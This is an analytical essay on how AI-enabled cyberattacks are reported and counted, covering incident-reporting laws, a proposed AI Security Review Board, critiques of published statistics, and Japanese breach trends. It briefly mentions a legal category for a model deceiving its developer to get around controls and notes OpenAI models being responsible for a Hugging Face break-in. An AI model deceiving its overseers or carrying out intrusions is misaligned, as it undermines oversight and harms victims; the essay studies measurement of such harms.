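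The new form also uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts. The catalogue has had an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools since 2024, but it belongs to the preparation stage, which happens on the attacker's side, so a victim describing what it observed would seldom have grounds to choose it.

Adding a question about AI would cost very little, but finding out the answer would cost more. CISA expects about 26,000 respondents a year and puts the total burden at 198,250 hours and $8.9 million, or about $45 an hour. At that rate, a question that took each respondent five minutes would cost them about $97,000 a year in total.

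The other laws have different purposes. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule, written for investors, requires a company to describe the incident and its effect on the business, but lets the company leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The size of a loss doesn't show whether AI was used, so these filings may help only with the harm column of the table. Under NIS2, the victim's final report must give the type of threat or the root cause that probably triggered the incident. Of the four laws, this comes closest to requiring victims to report AI use, but a hospital could truthfully answer "phishing" without mentioning AI.

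Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should first identify the decisions that incident reports are meant to inform, because those decisions determine the deadlines and the fields on the forms. He cites the US government's own count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting incidents, and 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. The simplest explanation for the missing question about AI may be that no routine official decision seems to depend on whether a particular attack used it.

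A broader reporting duty would not solve this either. *Breaking The Silence in Cyberspace*, a law journal article, argues for requiring organisations across the private and public sectors to report incidents to both the FBI and CISA. That might put the importer's attack on record, but the entry would still show only that someone had stolen a password and locked the files.

### Thirty British reports

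Under the UK's NIS Regulations, a 2018 law on network security, operators of essential services must report incidents with "a significant impact on the continuity" of those services. The reports ultimately go to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which is exempt from freedom-of-information law. Ali and Hicks therefore sent 22 requests to the regulators of each sector and allied bodies to find out what they hold.

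Of the 103 reports found for 2024, 30 concerned cybersecurity. The authorities did not give the type of attack for 14 of these. The drinking water regulator for England and Wales refused, citing national security, and the transport department also refused. Northern Ireland's finance department at first refused to disclose anything, then gave a count of eight and said that none had been a direct attack on the reporting organisation. The department responsible for health in England knew that five of its reports concerned ransomware but held no data on how the attackers had got in.

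The 30 reports cover fewer than 30 attacks, because five of the seven from Scotland's health service concerned one breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik. A researcher matching reports to an AI company's records would have to notice this to avoid counting one attacker five times.

An authority with no record of how the attackers got in is unlikely to know whether AI helped them. Ali and Hicks did not ask about AI, so their study can't rule out that some regulators have recorded its use.

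Ali and Hicks compared the 30 reports with the 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre counted in its 2024 reporting year, and inferred that the regulations may miss about two-thirds of serious incidents. The estimate is rough because the two counts cover different 12-month periods and the centre also handles attacks on organisations outside the regulated sectors, as they acknowledge.

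The threshold for reporting also skews reports toward ransomware, which interrupts a service, and away from espionage, which usually leaves it running. All five of the English health attacks were ransomware, whereas 5 of the 14 real attacks in CISA's 2024 advisories were espionage. GTG-1002, the best documented campaign run largely by AI, was also espionage. If it had stolen data from a British water company without interrupting the water supply, the company would probably not have had to report it.

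The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, would widen the definition of an incident to include events capable of causing an adverse effect. It would extend the rules to data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers, and require a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. As introduced, it doesn't require a full investigation of the root cause.

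Public data is even less detailed. The EU's report on NIS incidents in 2024 attributed 51% to system failures and 37% to malicious actions, but did not break down the malicious ones by type of attack. For the US, *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025) argues that policymakers lack reliable measures of how much harm cyber incidents cause. For its report *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, took its examples of attacks that used AI from industry reporting. In one, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords.

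### What AI developers have to report

AI companies know which model was used and often the steps of the attack, so requiring them to report might supply information missing from victims' reports. In the US, these requirements come from the states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

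Hardly any criminal misuse would qualify under SB 53. GTG-1002 caused no known injuries or billion-dollar losses, and its operators, not the model, deceived Anthropic. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was large enough, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if a model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, and nobody has shown that the thieves used a model.

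Arnold and Llerena doubt that OpenAI was legally obliged to report the Hugging Face break-in, even though its own models were responsible. They point out that the duty would apply only once a developer had established deception and increased catastrophic risk, which are the kinds of things a report is meant to help people find out. A required report would need little more than the date and a brief summary.

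They propose that laws cover events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. To limit the cost, they would let companies report periodically and combine their incidents into anonymised totals. These totals may be enough to keep a government informed about new risks, but testing a benchmark would require a separate entry for each attack that includes the model version. Otherwise, nobody could match the attack to a loss.

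The EU asks for much more. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A 2025 code of practice lists what the reports should include, such as the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. Companies that sign the code commit to reporting within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Such a report would nearly fill a row of the table, but it would not cover what would have happened without AI.

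The weakness is that a company can report only the attacks it learns about. In the importer's case, the chatbot company would have nothing to report unless the importer, the police or another company told it about the attack, and the open-weight model's developer would have no record to check. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with governments outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Independent researchers would still not have access to it.

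### A review board with subpoena power

Egan and Nie, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 campaign only because it took place on Anthropic's own platform. They write that the US government "currently has no systematic way" to tell whether an attack resulted from novel AI capabilities or from conventional methods, so it lacks the evidence to adapt its defences and update its threat assessments. The reporting laws and the auditors' reliance on industry sources both support this point.

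They propose an AI Security Review Board, modelled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts set up in 2022 to investigate major incidents. One was the 2023 break-in at Microsoft, in which Chinese state hackers read US officials' email. The panel blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft said it was adopting all 16 of its recommendations. But the members worked part-time with few resources and could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the Trump administration dissolved the panel in early 2025. The new board would have full-time members who understand AI systems, its own funding, subpoena power and a duty to publish. It would carry out slower investigations to supplement the quick notifications that CIRCIA would provide.

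A board's subpoena power would be especially useful for testing benchmarks, because the board could order a victim to hand over its logs and an AI company to search its own for the same commands. Today this takes either a criminal investigation or the willingness of both sides to cooperate, which Hugging Face and OpenAI happened to have.

The cost would limit how many attacks the board could examine. The old board published only three reports. Full-time staff might manage more, if the government could hire them, but CISA still had hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). With so few investigations, a board would choose the most alarming cases. That is a sensible way to learn how new attacks work, but those cases would be a poor sample for testing a benchmark because they would leave out failed attacks,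 routine ones and those that used no AI.

Liability is a harder problem. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. Egan and Nie give their board two goals, learning and accountability, which can conflict because a company that expects a public verdict like Microsoft's has a reason to write down as little as possible. Australia's new review board carries out no-fault reviews, which would probably yield franker answers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Global Cyber Incident Reporting* that compulsory sharing tends to make companies share less, especially without protection from lawsuits. The Chamber has an interest in fewer obligations, but the Capital One ruling suggests that the worry about lawsuits is real.

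Egan and Nie therefore also want Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats but doesn't require them to share it. When they wrote in February 2026, the law was due to expire in September. Congress's stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, and the law is still in force as of 5 December. Business groups are pressing for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate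 stalemate* (2026)). If the law lapses, an AI company and a victim who want to compare traces of an attack will have less legal protection.

Like victims, the board can't report what it doesn't know. Even with Microsoft cooperating, the old board never learned how the hackers had obtained the signing key that let them into the email accounts. Microsoft said it no longer had the logs. A subpoena would not have recovered them, and it can't reach a model running on an attacker's own computer. Egan and Nie argue that freely available models make the board "even more critical". These models do create the greatest need for another source of evidence, but a board would also have the least to subpoena when attackers use them.

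A reporting form could at least distinguish victims who found no evidence of AI from those who never looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government receives 1,000 reports. In 100 the victim found evidence of AI, in 200 the victim looked and found none, and in 700 nobody looked. A form with only "yes" and "no" would show AI in 10% of attacks. Among victims who looked, the share is 33%, but that may be higher than the overall rate if they looked because something seemed odd. The government could then pick 30 of the 700 at random and investigate them. If it could determine whether AI was used in all 30 and found it in three, the share among the 700 would probably be between 2% and 27%. The total would then be between 115 and 285 of the 1,000 attacks, assuming the victims who looked were right.

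## What do published counts of AI-enabled attacks measure?

Official forms have no question about AI, so the quoted figures come from security companies, a university working paper and one security writer's database. Those published in 2025 and 2026 range from 16% of data breaches to 84% of ransomware attacks. Much of the gap comes from what each publisher counted. Some counted every attack by a group they believed used AI, while others asked victims whether they thought AI was used.

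### 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that attackers who used AI were behind 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware events, or 80.83%. Two of the four authors were from MIT's Sloan business school, and two were from Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper later that year, after several news outlets had repeated the figure.

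The 2,272 events are all the attacks in 2024 by eight groups that the authors labelled as AI users. As far as anyone can tell from the paper, they judged whether each group used AI but did not judge whether AI was used in any individual attack.

| Group | Events in 2024 | Source that the paper cites for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
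| Akira | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Black Basta | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | A security company's account of stopping an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Web page about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point research on an allegedly AI-powered group |

The four CISA advisories account for 1,707 events, three-quarters of the total. Siegel and colleagues call them overviews of the groups and quote nothing from them about AI. The article on Akira was a forecast for the following year. Only the FunkSec source is plainly about a group already using AI, and its title includes the word "alleged".

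The percentage therefore depends heavily on how a few groups are labeled. It falls from 81% to 52% if LockBit is not counted as an AI user, and to 2.6% if only FunkSec is counted. LockBit rented its software to affiliates, who carried out the attacks, so one affiliate's use of a chatbot would be weak evidence about the others.

The denominator has a problem too. Another table in the paper gives yearly figures for ten groups, and their 2024 events add up to exactly 2,811. So the total leaves out every other ransomware group, and the only attacks it treats as free of AI are the 539 by Play and Medusa. But that table's title describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. The paper also describes the 2,811 events as covering 2023 and 2024, although the table lists 5,562 events for these groups in those two years. It also lists 117 events for RansomHub in 2023, before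 the group appeared in February 2024.

The paper's examples suggest that it uses the term "AI" loosely. It says LockBit's software uses AI models to choose when to lock a victim's files, often at night, at weekends or on holidays. Human criminals choose those times too, because fewer staff are at work. It also cites REvil, a group that set its ransoms according to the victim's finances, but anyone can look up a company's revenue. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread automatically from computer to computer in 2017, as AI-powered too.

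Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He said it claimed, falsely and without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI. He added that Emotet, one of the paper's examples, had not existed for many years. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, complained that the paper seemed to count a group if it used AI for anything, and never explained how it was known that the group did. He had tracked many of the groups in his job and said they did not use AI. He also said several had died out before 2023.

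The complaint about missing evidence is decisive. The claim that the groups did not use AI is harder to support, because someone who tracks a group through its victims and malware can't see whether a member asked a chatbot to fix some code. The defunct groups reflect badly on the paper but don't affect the percentage, because they appear as illustrations and are not among the eight.

MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying it was being updated after recent reviews. Siegel said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. Such a measure would be useful, but the paper had already put a measurement in its title. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that MIT Sloan also gave an accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Critics saw a possible conflict of interest,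 because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration.

### CrowdStrike's 89%

The security company CrowdStrike also counts by group. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the company found 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. He opens the article by saying that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled, which is a different claim because an AI-enabled adversary can also carry out attacks without AI.

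CrowdStrike's figure could rise without any change in what attackers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 17 groups use AI in both years and each carries out 100 attacks a year. If analysts know that nine of them use AI in the first year and that all 17 do in the second, the count rises 89%, from 900 to 1,700. If CrowdStrike instead applied one fixed list of groups to both years, the rise would be real, but it would be a rise in all of those groups' attacks, whether or not the attacks used AI.

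CrowdStrike has better grounds for its labels than the MIT paper had, because it described specific campaigns. One was a Chinese intelligence operation that used AI to create credible-looking consulting firms and approach former US government employees. Another involved LameHug, malware that got its instructions from a Qwen model. CrowdStrike's analysts concluded that LameHug was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware.

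That is a rare published judgement about uplift in a real case, and the conclusion was that AI gave roughly none. A count by group would not reflect this. If CrowdStrike labelled the Russian group behind LameHug as AI-enabled, the total would include all of that group's attacks, even those that did not involve LameHug.

### IBM's one in four

IBM's yearly study of data breach costs is based on interviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which covers 600 breached organisations, 16% of breaches "reportedly" involved attackers using AI. IBM (2026) announced that, in a new set of 602 organisations, one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, "a 56% increase over last year".

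IBM apparently compared the two figures directly, since 25 divided by 16 is 1.56. But the 25% is described as a share of all breaches and the 16% as a share of malicious ones. In the 2025 study, only 51% of breaches were malicious, and the rest came from human error or IT failures.

If the 16% was a share of all 600 breaches, it represents 96 breaches, or 31% of the 306 malicious ones, and the share of malicious breaches then fell from 31% to 25%. If it was a share of only the malicious breaches, it represents 49 breaches, and the share rose from 16% to 25%. Assuming that about half of the breaches in the 2026 study were also malicious, one in four is about 77 breaches, so the number either fell from 96 to 77 or rose from 49 to 77. The first reading fits IBM's 2025 wording better. However, a question about an attacker's tools makes sense only if there was an attacker, so Ponemon may have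 asked it only of victims of malicious breaches.

The people who answered had limited means of knowing whether attackers had used AI. For the 2025 study, Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people, including chief executives and heads of finance as well as security staff. Only half of the organisations had discovered the breach themselves, and the others heard about it from an outsider or the attacker. If Ponemon had called the furniture importer, the owner might have said that AI was involved because the email to his clerk was so well written. He would have been right, but he would have given the same answer if a fluent criminal had written it without AI.

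Phishing made up 37% of the AI-driven attacks in the 2025 study, and those cases may rest on the weakest kind of evidence. Without them, the share of breaches involving AI-driven attacks falls from 16% to about 10%. Deepfakes, which are fake video, images or audio of real people, made up another 35%. Victims can judge these better because the executive who supposedly made a call can deny making it, although a good human mimic might fool them too.

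In the same 2025 report, 8% of organisations were unsure whether a breach had involved their own AI systems, and 11% were unsure about AI tools that employees used without permission. The report gives no such figure for attackers' use of AI, which is much harder for a victim to see, so we can't tell whether respondents who didn't know answered no, guessed yes or dropped out. The survey can't provide the error rates needed for the error correction described earlier.

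IBM's cost figures don't establish that AI makes breaches more harmful. In 2026, AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches. But the overall average presumably includes accidents, as it did in 2025, when insider errors and system errors were the cheapest kinds at about $3.6 million each. A comparison with other malicious breaches would be fairer. The difference may also reflect who the victims were. Most of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, with a high concentration in financial services, where breaches cost $6.3 million on average. In the 2025 study, breaches by attackers using AI cost $4.49 million, only $50,000 more than the average. The larger gap in 2026 could mean that AI became far more damaging within a year, or that the two studies covered different kinds of cases.

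### The 84% figure

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (14 October 2026) describes 84% as a share of attacks in its headline but as a share of surveyed victims in its first sentence. The number comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), a survey by a company that sells protection for the systems that control employees' logins. In its summary, Semperis writes that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

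Two other figures in the summary suggest what "in some way" means. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack, and that 44% of victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, so the headline figure is probably their sum. The sum is valid only if no victim belonged to both groups, for instance because the survey allowed one answer. Otherwise, it counts some victims twice and the true share is lower.

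On this reading, fewer than half of the victims in the 84% reported attackers who brought their own AI. The others reported something closer to the Binance theft, where the thieves took over an internal tool. A benchmark of a model's hacking skill does not predict how often companies leave their own AI systems open to intruders.

The share of victims that report an AI attack can also be larger than the share of attacks that involved AI. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, 69% of the organisations had suffered several within a year. Suppose that 100 companies each suffer three attacks, and that AI plays a part in one of each company's three. All 100 companies could truthfully report an AI attack,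 but only a third of the attacks would have involved AI.

Other answers in the survey are surprising enough to raise doubts about how people understood the questions. Nineteen per cent of the 1,200 victims, or about 230, reported a physical intrusion by the attackers, and 23% reported swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to a person's home. Ransomware gangs do make physical threats, but a gang on another continent would find it hard to break into the premises of one victim in five.

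Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) states that 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. The victims were among 953 security staff surveyed in 12 countries, according to クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026). Palmer's headline, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026), more accurately uses "say". Victims can't confirm the effect, because they would need to know both that the attacker used AI and how the same attack would have gone without it.

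| Survey | Who answered | What the figure describes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | People at 600 breached organisations | Breaches in which attackers used AI | 16% |
| IBM, 2026 | People at 602 breached organisations | Malicious breaches that were AI-enabled | 25% |
| Semperis, 2026 | 1,200 staff at ransomware victims | Victims of an AI-based attack | 40% |
| Semperis, 2026 | The same 1,200 | Victims whose own AI the attackers exploited | 44% |
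| Proofpoint, 2026 | Ransomware victims among 953 security staff | Victims who said AI made the attack more effective | 65% |

AI can't make an attack more effective without playing some part in it, so Proofpoint's 65% should be lower than the share of attacks that involved AI. But it is well above Semperis' 40%. The figures may differ because the samples do, and because some of Proofpoint's respondents were thinking of their own hijacked systems. The simpler explanation is that people tend to agree when a survey suggests that a clever new technology defeated them. All three companies also sell security products, so they benefit from high numbers, though that doesn't prove they shaped the questions to get them.

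### Verizon's 31%

Verizon found that 31% of breaches, roughly 6,800, began with an exploited software flaw, and it could count them without any judgement about AI. Thailand's computer emergency team and the news site Hackread both mistook the 31% for the share of breaches that involved AI. A reader of either account would think that someone had looked for AI in thousands of breaches and found it in almost a third.

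The share of breaches that involved AI could be higher or lower than 31%, and we can't tell which from Verizon's count of entry methods. Some of the attackers in the 31% got in with published exploit code and no help from a model, and many who did use AI are left out because they sent phishing emails or logged in with stolen passwords.

### 289 published incidents

The most transparent count is a public database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which listed 289 incidents between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. Daniel Miessler built it to find out how much attackers really use AI, as he explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). Each incident is an operation that an AI company, security firm, government or news outlet described in public, and in which someone stated or credibly suspected that AI was used.

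Each incident has one of three grades:

- Confirmed (146 incidents). The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as usage records, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model.
- Strong (110). A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from artifacts, such as comments in the code that look machine-written.
- Suspected (33). AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or rests on the attacker's own claim.

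These grades are more informative than a single percentage because readers can discard the ones they don't trust. Someone who doubts that analysts can recognise AI-written code would discard many of the "strong" cases. IBM's judgement about Slopoly would fit the definition of "strong", but detectors of AI-written code have performed badly in tests.

The label "confirmed" depends on who made the statement and on what evidence, and it doesn't require a second source. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases do not. This is partly unavoidable because, for example, only Anthropic can see what happened in a Claude account. But an error by one company would go into the database as a confirmed fact.

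The database also covers more than hacking. All five incidents from 2023 involve faked faces or voices, as do at least 10 of the 27 from 2024. One is the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which an employee in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. It is a rare confirmed case with a known loss. Faking a face doesn't require solving any of Cybench's puzzles, so a benchmark of hacking skill shouldn't be expected to forecast this kind of fraud. Other entries concern romance scams and a faked kidnapping. Including such cases is reasonable in a general record of AI crime, but anyone using the database to test a cyber benchmark would have to remove them first.

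The most important missing detail for testing a benchmark is the model's name, which is absent from 170 of the 289 incidents. The model is named in the other 119, which helps, but the name alone may not identify the version that the benchmark scored.

*AI Hacking Incidents* counts published reports, and warns that these counts "show what got noticed and written up". Its yearly totals rise from 5 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The sixfold increase since 2024 therefore doesn't establish that AI attacks increased sixfold.

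The number of incidents in the database depends on how many attacks used AI and on the chance that each one led to a published report. Suppose attackers used AI in 1,000 attacks every year. If 2.7% of those attacks became public in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 17.7% in 2026, the database would contain 27, 80 and 177 incidents for those years, which are its actual counts.

There are good reasons to think the chance of publication rose. Each of the five incidents dated February 2024 corresponds to a state-linked group that Microsoft and OpenAI named in a joint announcement, and three of the six from October 2024 come from a single OpenAI report, so two publications account for 8 of the year's 27 incidents. Since then, Anthropic has begun publishing detailed reports on misuse, Talos has found attackers' session logs, and ARTEX has spread, so investigators can look for its consoles. Miessler also built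 the site in a few weeks in late 2026, so he had to search for old reports long after they appeared but can collect new ones as they come out.

Published counts could also understate growth in the use of AI. A phishing email written by a chatbot was news in early 2024, but few people would write a report about one now. If journalists and analysts stop mentioning AI because it has become ordinary, the database's totals could level off while the use of AI keeps growing. So the true increase may be smaller or larger than the increase in the totals.

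The database describes AI as running the attack in none of its 27 incidents from 2024, 13 of 80 from 2025, and 79 of 177 (45%) from 2026. An increase in reporting would not by itself change these shares, but a growing preference for dramatic cases would, and a security company has more to gain from publishing an attack that a model ran than one in which it corrected the grammar. Still, the rise from none to 79 is hard to explain by that preference alone, especially since analysts in 2024 would surely have publicised such an attack if they had recognised one. The rise is good evidence that attackers now use AI to run operations in a way they rarely did before, but it doesn't show how common these operations are.

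The count depends heavily on the unit, as a comparison with the MIT paper shows. For 2024, the database lists one operation each for Black Basta and FunkSec, two of the paper's eight groups, and none for the other six. The paper counted 263 AI-related events that year for those two groups and 2,009 for the other six. Neither source gives the true number of AI-enabled attacks, because the database misses AI use that nobody wrote up and the paper includes attacks in which nobody found AI use.

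Miessler runs a second site, which tracks 154 open-source AI attack frameworks. Fourteen have turned up in real attacks, by 26 groups, and seven of those have links to confirmed breaches. Unlike the list of incidents, this one includes the 140 frameworks that investigators have not yet seen in use, so researchers can check whether attackers choose the frameworks that do better in tests. The result would reflect popularity only among attackers whose tools investigators could identify, because a framework used only on well-hidden servers would be counted among the 140.

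## Can AI's effect be seen in overall attack trends?

All of these counts depend on somebody judging whether particular attackers used AI. Researchers could avoid that judgement by looking for AI's effect in overall attack trends. A road authority can similarly estimate the effect of a lower speed limit without knowing which crashes it prevented. It compares the number of crashes before and after the change, and checks whether similar roads that kept the old limit also got safer. For cyberattacks, researchers could compare the number of attacks, their speed and their victims before and after a capable AI tool reached attackers.

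### Before and after

The roads that kept the old limit are the comparison group. They are used to estimate what would have happened anyway, which nobody can observe for a single attack. The method needs an assumption at each step, and economists call it difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest.

| Step | What it assumes | How it can fail |
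|---|---|---|
| Pick the date when attackers got the tool | They took it up quickly | Adoption is gradual, and other tools come out in the same months |
| Count attacks before and after | Victims notice and report the same share throughout | News coverage makes more victims check their logs |
| Pick a comparison group that AI helps attackers with less | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | Attackers leave one group to go after the other |
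| Credit AI with the remaining difference | Nothing else changed for only one group | A flaw in popular software becomes public that month |

The best date for a before-and-after comparison may not be a model's release. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, said that attackers were getting good results from "older models" with safeguards that are easy to overcome. The change in 2026 was in the software around the models, especially ARTEX, which came out in July. Comparing attacks before and after a new model's release could therefore show no change, while the same comparison for ARTEX showed a large one. Even a clear jump after July would be hard to use for testing a benchmark, because an older model's score was the same in June as in October.

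A comparison group is also hard to find, since attackers with AI can reach every country and industry. One option is to use data losses not caused by hacking. Japanese companies must report serious leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, whether the cause was a hacker or a medical letter sent to the wrong address. *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* gives 19,417 reports of all kinds in the year to March 2026, and MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026) gives 6,101 in the following three months. For unauthorised access, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports in the year to March, and the commission's own table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives 514 in the following three months.

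| Reports to the commission | Average quarter, year to March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 314 | 514 | +64% |
| Everything else | 4,540 | 5,587 | +23% |

If hacking reports had grown by 23% like the rest, there would have been about 386 of them. The other 128 are the estimated effect of whatever changed for hacking alone, which could be AI, a busy new criminal group or a security hole in a popular program. The comparison group also includes some hacks, because the hacking figures leave out finance, telecoms and government bodies, and hacks on those are counted in the second row. Still, AI attacks don't cause mistakes such as misaddressed letters, so the 23% rise suggests that companies were either getting more careless or reporting more of everything, months before the autumn.

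### Japan's 830 reports

Reports of unauthorised access then rose much faster.

| 2026 | Reports | Per day | Leaks known to affect over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The October rate was about nine times the spring rate and five times September's. But the commission's table doesn't record whether AI was used. The link to AI comes from news coverage such as *Double Trouble* (2026), which reports that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered" with AI tools, without saying who thinks so. The 830 is a count of reports about hacking, and the only feature of that count that could support a link to AI is its timing.

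One event can also produce several reports. According to the commission's notes, a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report it. セカヤサAIブログ's *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (2026), a blogger's list of Japanese data leaks, records a ransomware attack on the hosting company IDC Frontier on 7 October that disrupted services for 495 companies and local governments. Nobody has shown that all of them filed reports, but if they did, the remaining 335 reports would still come to 21 a day, nearly four times the spring rate and twice September's. That attack therefore can't explain the whole rise, though several like it could.

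Attacks on suppliers did become more common. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports a survey by MM Research Institute, a private firm, which found fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of cloud services for businesses until the summer and 52 in November. One of the November breaches, at Plaid's KARTE service on the 13th, affected about 2,200 companies. If half of them filed a report, that attack alone would have led to more reports than the commission received in the first half of October. The institute counted 237 breaches of all kinds in November, far fewer than the commission's 830 for half a month. This may be because the institute counts each attack once while the commission counts each company's report, or because attacks had slowed down.

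### Other explanations for October

Publicity probably prompted some of the reports. The commission issued a public alert about large leaks on 7 October, in the middle of the 16 days, and by 12 October the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*). The commission files each report under the month it arrives, so extra checking in October would also add break-ins from the summer to that month's count.

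But publicity should mostly add small leaks that companies would otherwise have missed or kept quiet about, and reports of large leaks increased even faster. The commission received 7 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in the 91 days from April to June and 22 in the first 16 days of October, an 18-fold increase in the daily rate. Duplicate reports by suppliers and their customers could inflate this figure as well, and the numbers are preliminary. In 197 of the October cases, the company didn't yet know how many people were affected.

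A rule change is a less likely explanation. Japan has required companies to report such leaks since April 2022. If the commission had quietly widened that requirement, reports of lost documents should have jumped on the same day.

A single widely exploited flaw is generally a better candidate, but the best-known one came too late for the Japanese figures. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes a PHP flaw that was a decade old. The Japanese count stops on 16 October, so PHP flaws could explain it only if attackers were already exploiting them by then.

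The PHP case also makes it harder to define an effect "caused by AI". If researchers find a flaw with AI and criminals then exploit it by hand, AI contributed to the attacks even though each would correctly be recorded at level 0. A before-and-after comparison would attribute those attacks to AI, which is correct for measuring whether AI increased harm but not for judging what a model did for the attacker.

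There may also be more attackers. This is a rival explanation only if they came for reasons unrelated to AI, because an AI framework that lets beginners run attacks would attract more of them. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that foreign hackers used to avoid Japanese companies because of the language. If AI removed that barrier, attacks on Japanese firms should have grown faster than attacks on English-speaking ones, and phishing should have grown faster than attacks on web servers, which need little Japanese. A lower language barrier doesn't explain why reports multiplied within weeks, since chatbots had been writing fluent Japanese for about three years.

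Evidence that would separate these explanations mostly sits in the individual reports, and the commission publishes only totals.

| Explanation | What the reports should show |
|---|---|
| One attack, many reports | Many victims share a supplier |
| One widely exploited flaw | Victims run the same software, and new cases drop once they patch it |
| New reporting rules | Lost documents and other non-hacking leaks jump on the same date |
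| More attention | Many of the break-ins are small and happened months earlier |
| More attackers without AI | Many distinct intruders, working at human speed |
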